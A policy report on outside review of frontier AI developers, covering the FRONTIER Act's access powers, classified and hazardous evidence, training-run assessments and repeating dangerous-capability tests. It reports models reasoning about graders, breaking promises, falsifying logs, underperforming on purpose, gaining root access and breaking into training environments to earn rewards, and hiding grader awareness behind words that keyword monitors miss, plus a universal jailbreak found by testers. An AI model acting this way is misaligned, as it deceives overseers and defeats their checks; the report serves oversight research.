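The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the first federal system of compulsory access for frontier AI reviewers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In early September, it listed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July.

The bill has two levels of review. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also need continuous assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation". The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate and would have to consider risks from internal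 use as well as from released models.

The assessor would have timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only security rules that were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the developer and the responsible official in the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not soften the wording first. The report would have to describe any material limit on the assessor's access. The official could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings or follow up an incident.

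The penalties may be too small to deter the companies concerned. Refusing access would cost a very large developer up to $1 million per violation per day. A month's refusal could cost $30 million, or 0.3% of the $10 billion in spending that puts a company in this category. A developer that wanted to release a model before a rival might decide to pay. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

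The bill relies on private assessors and gives officials no power to enter premises, issue subpoenas or question staff. Officials could request the unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials, but the section on daily fines does not cover refusing that request, so the attorney general would again have to seek an injunction. The bill also has no rule preserving privilege when a developer gives documents to an assessor or the government.

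The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, including a duty to give reviewers access to models or training data. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

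| Power | Who gets the evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | European Commission and experts it appoints | Before or after harm, for models on the EU market |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | Before harm, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by the developer | Before harm, but voluntary |
| FTC subpoena | Federal officials | Before harm in principle |
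| State attorneys general's subpoenas | State officials | After harm in the Hugging Face case |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Auditor or licensed assessor; officials on request | Before and after harm |

### What compulsion does to a review

People facing a legal demand tend to answer only the question they are asked. Anthropic corrected its claim about pressure on its model's chain of thought after METR asked a follow-up question in a cooperative review. Under subpoena, a company would probably send the uncorrected claim through its lawyers, who would have little reason to volunteer doubts about it. But a company can stop cooperating whenever it wants, and one with something serious to hide is the most likely to do so. When a legal demand is needed, the British rule that protects a witness's answers helps somewhat, because an engineer can speak without supplying evidence for their own prosecution.

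Legal powers can work very quickly or very slowly. An inspector with a right of entry can arrive the same day, but a company can contest an FTC demand in court for months, and the model in dispute might be out of date before a judge rules. The European Commission's powers also take time if it first requests documents, finds them inadequate and then begins an evaluation. Standing access is faster than any of these because the reviewer's right to enter is already settled. Voluntary access can be just as fast, as when METR was working inside Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's pledge.

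A regulator that wins access to internal evidence must also be able to assess it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes AI assessment as an open technical and policy challenge, with tests that often fail to measure what assessors intend. A legal demand for rollouts or monitoring code won't fix this. Few people can assess such evidence, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. Commissioning experts is the cheapest option, provided the regulator keeps enough technical staff to choose them well and notice a poor report.

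Governments can also misuse these powers. Officials might demand records to punish a company for criticising them, or pass training methods to the military or a favoured competitor. If officials copied model weights, thieves would have another place to steal them from. Developers' fear of such misuse is a reason to write limits into the statute, but not to reject compulsion.

In UK financial law, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has a special financial stability power to demand information, even from businesses it does not supervise. It must normally give the recipient a warning with reasons and a chance to respond, but it can skip these steps if it needs the information without delay. It could not use the power until it had published a policy with the Treasury's approval.

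The FRONTIER Act would place similar limits on its strongest power, an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would normally expire after 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify it. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same ground by other means. That would prevent improvised bans, but it would also leave one official to decide whether the evidence justified acting.

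## Handling evidence too dangerous to share openly

Some of the files an inspector or auditor gets access to may hurt people outside the company if they leak. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, the developer's staff write questions about the hard steps and keep the model's best answers. Tests of hacking ability can produce working attacks on software that nobody has repaired yet. Material like this is an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm when the wrong person learns it.

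### How a hazard differs from a trade secret

A developer can choose in a contract to accept the risk of a trade secret leaking, because it would bear most of the loss. But the loss from a leaked correct answer about weapons would fall on people outside the contract, and no award of damages could undo it. The developer's consent is therefore not a good enough reason to share the answer.

Some hazards also last much longer than others. A software flaw stops being dangerous once most users have installed the patch, while a weapon design may stay dangerous for decades.

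A developer often can't judge this evidence alone. Suppose a model answers a question about nuclear weapons and the developer's physicists find the answer plausible. Only people with access to weapons secrets can tell whether it is right, and the physicists can't lawfully see those secrets without government approval. The developer therefore can't tell whether its safeguards let through a harmless mistake or a serious leak, so its safety case could overstate or understate the risk. More of the relevant biology is public, but recognizing that plausible instructions would fail can still take a specialist with years of laboratory experience.

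### Tiers and reading rooms

The table lists the main ways to handle hazardous evidence, from the most open to the most closed.

| Arrangement | Who may see the evidence | Time it adds | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | A few specialists see everything; other reviewers see summaries | Usually days or weeks, to sort and redact | Scores, an outline of the method, and the conclusion |
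| Secure reading room | Approved reviewers, on site, without taking copies | Travel and supervised hours for every visit | The reviewers' conclusions, after someone checks their notes |
| Cleared reviewers | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Months for anyone not yet cleared | An unclassified summary, after government review |
| Government-run tests | Officials and, in part, the developer | Up to 30 days under the US framework | Whatever the agency chooses or agrees to publish |
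| Full classification | Cleared officials and contractors | Months to clear staff; often decades before release | Sometimes only the fact that the work took place |

With tiered disclosure, a public report on a biology test might give the model's score and the average score of human specialists. Ordinary reviewers would also see the topics and grading rules, and two or three biologists would read the questions and answers. However, the developer usually assigns the tiers and may put a result in the most restricted one because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous. At least one outsider should see everything and be able to challenge the tier assignments, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions.

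An access tier can also be temporary. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and reported them privately. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and the public learned about them later.

Reviewers using a secure reading room leave their phones outside and read under supervision. This works for a forty-page report but badly for a large set of transcripts. At five minutes each, 3,000 model answers would take one person about six working weeks to read. The reviewer also couldn't use their own software to search or re-grade the answers unless the developer allowed that software into the room.

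### Clearance, need-to-know and secure facilities

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To read a particular file, a cleared person must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information agrees that the person needs it for a specific task. They must then read it in an approved place. For the most sensitive US intelligence, this is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room that officials have inspected for protection against eavesdropping.

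If the reviewer has to test a model on classified questions, the model has to be in the secure environment. The developer must either install the weights on approved computers or make the model available through a classified cloud service, and must do this again for each new checkpoint.

In late 2024, a US Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average and a Secret clearance four to five, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a reviewer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day a model came out would probably get it after the developer had released two more. Evaluators therefore need to get reviewers cleared before there is a particular model to review.

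Reviewers need a government agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them for a security clearance. People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also, usually for life, submit related writing for government review before publishing it. A cleared evaluator working inside a developer could therefore face redactions from both the company and the government.

### Tests run by governments

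Government testers already have staff with security clearances and secure rooms, and they can publish a result without revealing the attack that produced it. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

The institute also tested the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from getting such help. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to take the company's word about the safeguards it released. A government test supports a safety case only if the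 testers can check the safeguards again after they are fixed.

US testing of AI models' hacking ability has become more secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

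The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. BGR considers the framework a workable starting point but accepts that some may disagree with the 30-day window.

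The administration finished the framework by 1 August but kept it confidential. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The White House had previewed it to selected technology companies, and *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

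A day earlier, 28 organisations had asked the president to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the other signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. ARI (2026) accepts that the government may have to withhold some portions, but argues that it must disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories worry that a framework known only to the largest companies will favour those companies, and that Congress is writing AI law without having seen it.

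Their case is strong because a test's rules are much less dangerous to publish than its tasks. Publishing the tasks could help attackers and would let developers train on them. The exact threshold may also deserve protection, since a company could tune a model to score just below it. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing what a developer must hand over, what it gets back, or how it can dispute a decision. If a developer cites a federal test as evidence, a safety case reviewer can't tell what the result means without reading those rules.

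### Nuclear information and full classification

Most US secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. In 1946, Congress feared that a discovery about nuclear weapons could spread before any official had seen it, particularly if the discoverer worked outside government. The Atomic Energy Act therefore restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. The law calls this information "Restricted Data", and lawyers often call it "born secret". The restriction does not expire automatically and lasts until the government removes the information from the category.

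The courts have barely tested how far the law on Restricted Data reaches. In 1979 the government won an order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author had worked from unclassified sources. It dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the principle. On a plain reading of the law, a correct design detail written by a model could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, even if the developer had no government contract. A company that thoroughly tested its model for such details on its own could end up with material that its staff cannot lawfully hold.

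Anthropic had the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, test Claude models in a secure environment, starting in 2024. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about topics such as nuclear power or medicine. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to receive. The engineers used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, and tested it on artificial examples. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones.

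A classifier built on warning signs from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a good way to turn classified knowledge into a working safeguard, but it leaves a gap in the safety case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance from its tests, so Anthropic itself relies on evidence it hasn't fully seen. An outside reviewer can examine the classifier, but would need a security clearance and the agency's consent to find out whether the warning signs cover the most dangerous questions.

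### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet data private and proves who sent it. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

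The public heard about the findings in stages. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. At least one other company knew more than the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, as saying it had received a briefing but couldn't give all the details.

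Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but he declined to name them. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse, when asked who had made it, referred the question to the NSA.

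His statement cleared up one confusion. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the newer post-quantum standards on 30 November, and many people had assumed that the NSA's warning was about that attack. It is harder to judge how much the confirmation supports the finding itself. The NCSC has the expertise to assess such a result and a reputation to protect, but Martin's report doesn't explain how it assessed this one. The two companies' separate work might be better evidence, although their statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weaknesses.

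The secrecy had harmful effects. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which Bitcoin plunged, cybersecurity shares soared and even experts struggled to judge the threat. The secrecy was also incomplete, because advice to defenders gives clues to everyone else. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. One cryptographic engineer used the guidance to guess which family of algorithms the discovery affected.

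Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. Outsiders could check that work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only somewhat reduces the work needed to break a code is harder to check, and may need both a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

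The companies could give the public some of that assurance without revealing the December methods. If an attack is practical to run, an independent cryptographer could create a new key and challenge the companies to forge a signature for that key. If it isn't, the companies could publish a hash of their full write-up now, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered the write-up.

Both companies also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The undisclosed discovery would be an obvious way to test that safety claim. A reviewer without access to it could try the July attacks instead, but the developer may have trained the model to refuse those specific attacks.

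### Small pools, excess secrecy and unchecked findings

Few people understand all three of frontier models, weapons science and classified work, and citizenship rules make the pool smaller. The United States normally clears only its own citizens, so an evaluator with an international staff would have to exclude some of its best people. Foreign governments also have trouble getting access. Britain learned of the cryptographic discovery through a long-standing intelligence partnership that most countries don't have. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model on the European market, but not to an American agency's classified results. Earlier in the year, Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the US were worried about lacking access to Claude Mythos Preview. Even CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, reportedly didn't have it.

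Governments can avoid sharing some dangerous evidence by each writing and running their own test questions. That duplicates work, but two agencies that reach the same conclusion with different questions are more convincing than one agency repeating what another told it.

Over-classification is an old problem. Thomas Kean, who chaired the US commission on the September 11 attacks, judged that about three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. An official can lose a career over a leak but rarely suffers for classifying too much. In AI testing, the same habit could hide the poor test result of a company that the government depends on. Agencies can limit the damage by classifying each paragraph separately, so that they can publish the harmless ones, and by setting a date to reconsider the rest. For a software flaw, that date could be a few months after the flaw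 is fixed.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, raises a harder objection. He reports that the experts who know about the cryptographic discovery are sworn to secrecy and risk being cut off from further information if they speak. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that the NSA did so, and nobody without classified access can answer the question. But an agency that breaks codes has a conflict of interest when it helps decide how much to reveal about a broken one. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. They would need clearances too, so a government that wants their advice in the next case would have to start vetting them now.

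## Examining the training run

A reviewer can usually read the records of a training run without a security clearance, because few of the records would endanger the public if they leaked. Developers still guard them as some of their most valuable trade secrets. Reviewers want to see the records because training may have rewarded behaviour that the finished model no longer shows.

In July 2026 Apollo Research proposed that third parties carry out Training-Run Assessments of frontier models. These would cover post-training and have three tiers: testing intermediate checkpoints, inspecting the training data, and reviewing how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the proposal being adopted.

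### How a tendency can disappear from view

Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it judges well when it can safely misbehave and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Both conditions are more likely to hold at the end of training than in the middle.

Suppose a model learns to satisfy its grader in order to protect some other aim. At first it has to work out the plan step by step, and a reviewer could read the plan in its chain of thought. An appendix to Apollo Research's proposal describes several ways in which further training could remove the traces:

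- Penalties for length discourage the model from writing out reasoning that has become routine.
- Training the model to sound helpful and harmless can affect the style of its private reasoning, so that it describes a bad plan in milder words.
- When a grader catches the model misbehaving, the model learns more about which situations are supervised and becomes more cautious.
- Engineers who find alarming reasoning may train the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning.

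The appendix gives a little over a 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards. This is a guess about a kind of model that nobody has yet found outside experiments. The appendix also acknowledges that the training history doesn't matter for many faults. If an early checkpoint used slurs, a reviewer can test whether the released model uses them. Training records are worth examining mainly for tendencies that tests of the final model can't rule out.

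OpenAI's o3 model is a real example of the problem. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that o3 had reasoned more and more about graders and oversight during the stage of reinforcement learning meant only to improve its abilities. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, a late checkpoint from this stage reasoned this way in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released model, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to be honest or had learned to stop writing about graders.

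The reasoning did not always become much less common. In an impossible coding task, the share of samples containing it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the share rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour also rose. A reviewer should therefore test the final model as well as the checkpoints.

### Testing checkpoints

The first tier requires intermediate checkpoints and their raw chains of thought, but no training data or algorithms. In the simplest version, the reviewer sends the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the rollouts. Apollo prefers a version in which the reviewer can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers. The reviewer compares results from the same tests across checkpoints, looking for tendencies such as power-seeking that rise and then vanish.

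Raw chains of thought are the main secret at risk, so the developer would limit how many leave its machines. It would also have to check the reviewer's code before running it. Apollo considers both problems manageable and thinks developers should start with the simple version now.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of Apollo and OpenAI, describes one such test. A model that acts to get a high grade behaves just like an honest model whenever the grader rewards honesty. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what o3 checkpoints believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented memos, articles and papers stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating the reverse.

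Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of about 300 samples in which the copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards task completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
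| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Over training, the model's behavior came to depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one. Comparing only the 87% with the 40% would miss this and suggest that the model had simply become more dishonest. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted honesty caused nearly all of the change in its behavior.

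A second test, on falsifying logs, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 tests, the preference for the grader's style grew during training, although the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests. The researchers then tried the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

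These results come from one training run, and the checkpoints had received no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. Still, reviewers have a practical reason to negotiate for more than query access. The style experiments alone needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, so repeating them requires permission to fine-tune the checkpoints or a developer willing to do it.

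Checkpoint tests can show that a tendency grew, at least on those tests, but the reviewer has to look at the training data to find out whether training rewarded it.

### Inspecting data and rewards

Apollo's second tier covers three kinds of input, in increasing order of sensitivity: the worked examples used for fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning environments with their graders, and the rollouts. To interpret the rollouts, the reviewer also has to learn some of the developer's secret methods.

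A high score does not always reinforce the behaviour that earned it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts cheats and scores 1. If the other seven also score 1, the cheat is only average and is not reinforced. If the other seven score 0, the average is 1/8, so the cheat scores 7/8 above it and is reinforced. A reviewer who sees only the cheat and its score can't tell whether training reinforced it.

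This arithmetic makes broken tasks especially dangerous. When no honest attempt can succeed, training reinforces a successful cheat as strongly as possible. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes such a task. An agent in training had to give a social media post a particular "updated" time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to take control of the machine, changed the time, and earned a reward. Another agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment where the original was stored, copied it, and also earned a reward.

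OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. The probing was particularly common when the expected tools or internet access were missing. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later use of similar techniques. That seems fair, since the rate of probing rose while some examples of it were rewarded, which makes it likely that the rewards had an influence but doesn't show how much. A stronger test would be to repeat part of the run without the broken tasks and see whether the probing still increased.

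No outside reviewer has published a check of this part of the account. METR investigated the break-in on site with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, but left the earlier training incidents out of scope (METR, 2026). In its own review, OpenAI searched millions of rollouts using automated monitors tuned to catch the behaviour seen in the incident. That tuning makes the monitors better at finding similar behaviour, but a reviewer would also want to search for behaviour nobody had thought of.

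*Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a more detailed recipe, from a team that audited its own reinforcement learning. Every one to three days, the team examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 environments. It used four kinds of check:

1. It looked for results that should be impossible, such as a session with two final scores.
2. It counted sessions lost to technical faults.
3. It searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files or fetching code from beyond the assigned task.
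4. It looked for large clusters of identical scores, which usually meant that a model could score by giving the same answer every time. It also reconstructed the work behind each environment's three best sessions to see what that work actually did.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. An outside reviewer could copy most of this procedure. Examining the highest-scoring sessions is especially useful because cheats tend to score well, so the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance what a cheat looks like.

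Finding the cause is harder. A developer can remove a single bad dataset that taught the model to game its training, but no single repair will work if hundreds of environments each rewarded the habit a little. Apollo Research says in its proposal that, from talking to developers' staff, it has the impression that developers usually trace failures to local causes. The developers may be right, but they also have an incentive to prefer explanations that make the problem easier to fix.

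Apollo suggests ways to start without giving reviewers access to all the training data. A developer could share only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or data from an old run whose secrets have lost most of their value. It could also run the reviewer's search prompts itself and return the scores. This last option reveals the least but gives the reviewer no raw examples for improving the prompts, so Apollo proposes returning a few, such as the highest-scoring ones. Sharing only the data between two checkpoints may miss the origins of a behaviour that began developing long before the first.

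### What a sample can rule out

The upper bound of about three divided by the sample size, which applies to transcripts of internal use, also applies to rollouts. It comes from a short calculation. If a share p of all rollouts contains the behaviour, and the reviewer reads n at random, the chance of encountering none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

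p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 1,300 rollouts, the bound is 0.23%. A run of ten million rollouts could therefore contain up to 23,000 cases.

This bound assumes that the reader recognises every case. If an automated search is run on the same sample and detects a share s of the cases, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so a search that detects half of them doubles the bound. However, an automated search can cover the whole run.

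| Search that finds nothing | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 random rollouts, every case recognised | 0.23% | 23,000 |
| 1,300 random rollouts, half of cases caught | 0.46% | 46,000 |
| All ten million rollouts, half of cases caught, each miss independent | 0.00004% | 4 |

The last row assumes that the search has an independent 50% chance of catching each case. If there were five cases, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But real searches don't miss at random. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the late o3 checkpoints used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for graders and oversight, which took extensive manual reading to notice. A search for the word "grader" might catch half of all cases and miss every one that used "scoreboard". Running that search over ten million rollouts would give the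 reviewer no evidence about those cases, leaving only the bound from the hand-read sample.

Some cases of grader awareness may not show up in the text of a training episode. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

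The catch rate is also uncertain. If a reviewer plants 20 known cases and the search catches 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, the bound for 1,300 rollouts rises to about 0.85%, or 85,000 cases in ten million.

A random sample can also easily miss a cheat that is confined to one environment. If a run uses 147 environments equally and the cheat appears in 5% of the rollouts from one of them, it appears in 0.034% of all rollouts. A random sample of 1,300 rollouts has a 64% chance of missing it. Reading the highest-scoring rollouts from each environment would probably find it much sooner if the cheat scores well.

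Reading more by hand soon becomes impractical. A bound of one in a million requires reading three million rollouts, which would take one person about 125 years at five minutes each. A sensible plan is to search everything automatically, read what the search flags, and then read a random sample of what it did not flag. The last step is the most likely to reveal a type of case that the search can't detect.

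### Reviewing the developer's responses

Under Apollo's third tier, which covers decisions, the developer would record what engineers saw and did each time they changed the run in response to a warning. The reviewer would then read this log in order, check that the changes match the run's history, and ask whether each one removed the cause of the problem or only a symptom.

Sharing a training log exposes fewer secrets than sharing the training data, and Apollo thinks developers could agree on a common format and share a redacted version. But a log is still only the developer's account, and Charnock and colleagues argue that judging training practices requires access to the training pipeline and observation of the staff who design and run it.

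Engineers who keep changing the run until the warnings stop are selecting for a model that no longer sets off warnings, so a series of individually sensible changes can leave faults hidden. If each change independently had a one-in-five chance of hiding a fault instead of fixing it, the chance that at least one of five changes had hidden a fault would be 67%.

A process review could establish how often this happened, but there is no agreed limit. Apollo hopes for a simple measure for comparing developers. Until one exists, a reviewer can report the number and type of interventions but will struggle to say whether a run passed.

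Apollo expects none of the three tiers to delay a release, because reviewers can work while training continues. It is less hopeful that developers will welcome the work as free debugging. Developers already look hard for faults that hurt performance, and they know their own systems better than outside reviewers do. Outsiders are most useful for finding faults that don't hurt performance, but developers have less reason to pay for that work.

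### Signs of trouble

Developers can give reviewers accurate records that leave out the most revealing part of a run. If a tendency lasted for only 5% of a run, four evenly spaced checkpoints would have about an 80% chance of missing it, and a developer that chose the checkpoints could pick four that all miss it. Reviewers should get a list of every saved checkpoint and choose their own, including some from just before and after each intervention. Published charts can also omit parts of a run. OpenAI's chart of rising infrastructure probing covers "some part of training" in one run that contributed to the model, so readers can't tell what happened in the rest.

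Missing branches of a training run are hard to notice. When engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint, the branch they abandon is not part of the finished model's direct history, but it may contain the clearest evidence of what went wrong. One sign of a missing branch is that the run used more computing power than its surviving branches account for. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a hardware failure, and should be able to produce a record of it.

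Repeated clean-up of the chain of thought is the most worrying sign. A single dataset of better-looking reasoning may be harmless, but if engineers add another each time alarming reasoning returns, the effect comes close to training directly against the chain of thought. The reviewer can use the promise test to compare checkpoints from before and after each clean-up. If the model writes less about graders but its behaviour still depends just as much on what it believes the grader wants, the clean-up has probably hidden this tendency.

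### METR and OpenAI's largest run

METR's planned work at OpenAI would come close to a full data inspection by an outsider. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will be able to sample relevant checkpoints, rollouts from training and testing, and monitor records, and to run experiments to draw out bad behaviour.

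The announcement doesn't specify how large the samples will be or who decides which checkpoints are relevant. Its list for METR doesn't include graders or intervention records, although the list may be incomplete. Apollo is due to receive intervention records for its assessment of whether training encouraged subversion. If OpenAI let the two teams share information, METR could look for rollouts from the days before each intervention, and Apollo could check whether the records omit problems that METR found.

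When the run began will affect how much METR can learn from its monitoring records. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many, but not all, of its frontier training runs. By late August it required such monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its largest planned run was on hold. A run that began under the new rule should have fuller records. In either case, the records can't include failures the monitors didn't flag, so METR will need a random sample of unflagged rollouts, large enough to support its conclusions about the failures OpenAI missed.

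## Repeating the developer's dangerous capability tests

Training records are most useful for judging what a model is inclined to do. When a developer claims that its model can't break into a network or help build a weapon, the main evidence is usually a test score, and a reviewer can try to repeat the test. But a low score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to measure it because the model refused the task, ran out of time, lacked a tool it needed or failed on purpose.

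The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score and the highest score it could achieve with better prompts, tools or further training. Nobody can measure the gap directly because the highest possible score is unknown. A reviewer who legitimately gets a higher score than the developer has found part of the gap. If the reviewer gets the same score, they may have reached the model's limit or repeated the developer's mistakes.

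### Telling a weak model from a weak test

| What the reviewer needs | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint the developer tested | A change in the model between the two tests |
| A helpful-only version | Refusals that look like inability |
| Raw chain of thought | Deliberate underperformance, or a refusal disguised as a failed attempt |
| The developer's tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and retry) | A model held back by poor equipment |
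| Permission to fine-tune | A skill that prompting alone doesn't bring out |
| The grading code | Correct answers marked wrong, or cheating marked right |
| Full transcripts | Broken tasks and runs that stopped early |
| Time | Faults in the reviewer's own set-up |

Developers sometimes use one product name for two checkpoints. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but users of its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July versions under the same names. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer may be tempted to submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that would identify it without revealing anything about its design.

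Developers use helpful-only models in their own tests, so a reviewer who has only the public version may be running a different test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, describes using a helpful-only variant to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence operation. OpenAI has given outside testers in cybersecurity and biology versions of its models with and without safety mitigations. Comparing the two versions also shows how much the mitigations reduce the help a user gets.

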